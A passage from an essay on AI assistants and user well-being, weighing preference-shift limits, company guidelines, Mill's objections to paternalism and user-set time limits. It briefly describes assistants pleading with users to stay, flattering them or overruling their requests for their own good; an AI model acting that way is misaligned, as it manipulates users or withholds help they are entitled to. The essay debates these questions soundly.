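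- It may shift the person's preferences only so far in total, and only so fast.
- It may not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

For the limit on shifting preferences, they compare the person's expected preferences with the system, θ, and without it, θ₀. The distance *d* between the two must stay below a ceiling at every step, and the distances must add up to no more than a budget *B*:

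*d*(θ₁, θ₀₁) + *d*(θ₂, θ₀₂) + … ≤ *B*

The 3 a.m. user might pass some of these tests and fail others. They may not regret anything after a year, but their preferences will have moved far from where they would otherwise have been. Kanwal and Tran do not settle how to measure that distance, how large the budget should be or which baseline to use. They also acknowledge that a baseline of life without intervention works badly for someone who is already addicted, because helping that person means changing what they want.

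The largest companies have written some of these ideas into the documents that guide their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, warns that technology can easily serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests, and says Claude should not do this. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. We return to such a person because they improve our lives, not out of compulsion. Under the constitution, people may rely on Claude if they would endorse doing so on reflection, and Claude can provide emotional support while helping them find support elsewhere. The constitution also treats moralising and paternalism as forms of disrespect.

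OpenAI added a section on real-world ties to its Model Spec in October 2025, a few months before it described the commitment not to optimise for time users spend on site that doesn't benefit them. The section discourages language and behaviour that could contribute to isolation or to emotional reliance on the assistant. Under either document, an assistant could talk to the user at 3 a.m., but it should take an interest in their friends and shouldn't plead with them to stay. The model has to guess what the user would endorse on reflection, usually from the conversation alone, which may leave out relevant facts, such as that the user starts work at eight.

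### The case for giving people what they ask for

An assistant that tells a user to go to bed has to judge that user's life correctly. The user might be recently widowed, or caring for a sick parent with no other free hours, or relying on the conversation to keep from drinking. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Outsiders, he wrote, rely on general presumptions when they interfere, and these may be wrong or misapplied to the particular case. A company that builds its view of healthy living into a chatbot can misjudge far more people than a friend could, because it repeats the mistake with every user whom the view doesn't fit.

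The company could make fewer mistakes if it knew more about its users, but it would have to watch them more closely. Anderson and colleagues suggest that a well-being mode monitor users for increasing distress, disrupted sleep or work, and dependence on the assistant for ordinary decisions. Many people would find that more intrusive than an assistant that did as they asked. A company with permission to overrule users for their own good could also abuse that permission, for instance by falsely claiming that a rival's product was bad for them.

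Better information wouldn't settle what a good life is. Some monks and nuns get up in the middle of the night to pray and think the lost sleep is worth it. A hedonist might think the evenings are the best part of the user's life, while someone who puts family first might think they are wasted. Denton and colleagues concede that standards of well-being differ between cultures. Any target other than what people ask for has to favour some of these views, and the people who choose it will mostly be employees of a few technology companies. Respecting requests at least treats people with different views the same way.

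Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, adds the commercial objection that people will not buy AIs that overrule them. If one assistant ends the conversation at midnight and another keeps talking, the user can switch in a minute. The first company then loses a customer, and the user sleeps no more than before. The revolt of Replika's users in 2023 suggests that this fear is realistic. The objection applies to every target in this section that departs from what customers want, however well its designers understand what is good for people. A company could adopt such a target only if its customers agreed with it, failed to notice it or had no alternative.

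### Limits that users set for themselves

These objections are strongest against an assistant that refuses requests. Developers can do a good deal for users without refusals by training the assistant not to beg people to stay, invent reasons to continue or flatter them. This overrules nobody and doesn't require a theory of the good life. Full compliance also isn't neutral, because an assistant has to respond somehow when a user says it's late, and its developers have influenced whether it answers "sleep well" or asks another question.

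People sometimes accept being overruled, and even pay for it, if they set the terms. They hire personal trainers, and most people given the time-limit tool in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues kept using it. Similarly, the user could tell the assistant at lunchtime to end the conversation at midnight and ignore requests to continue. This answers much of the complaint about paternalism, because the user sets the standard. It also answers Barnett, because the customer has asked for the restriction and may prefer a product that offers it.

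Setting a limit in advance doesn't settle what the assistant should do when the user changes their mind. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman named Alice who tells her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant always obeys the latest request, the limit has no effect, but if it never does, Alice can't escape a decision that she may have good reason to drop. A workable compromise is to have changes to a limit take effect the next day, as in the phone experiment. The assistant should make an exception for emergencies, since a person in crisis at 1 a.m. needs an answer right away.

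Limits that people choose will mostly help those who know they have a problem, and the user may not think they have one. An assistant could raise the question at a calmer time, for example by mentioning at lunch that the user has talked with it past 2 a.m. on twenty of the last thirty nights and asking whether they are happy with that. Anderson and colleagues admit that even an optional mode steers people through its defaults, labels and framing, and a question like this would steer them too. But the user can say yes, which would give the assistant better evidence of a reflective preference than any number of late-night ratings. A company that earned money from late-night use would have a reason not to let its assistant ask.

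A personal limit protects only the person who sets it, not other people whom the product harms, or future people if the money helps to pay for dangerous systems. The objection to paternalism is also much weaker in those cases. Mill thought that society may restrain people to prevent harm to others, and a rule against endangering everyone doesn't require anybody to decide how other people should run their own lives.
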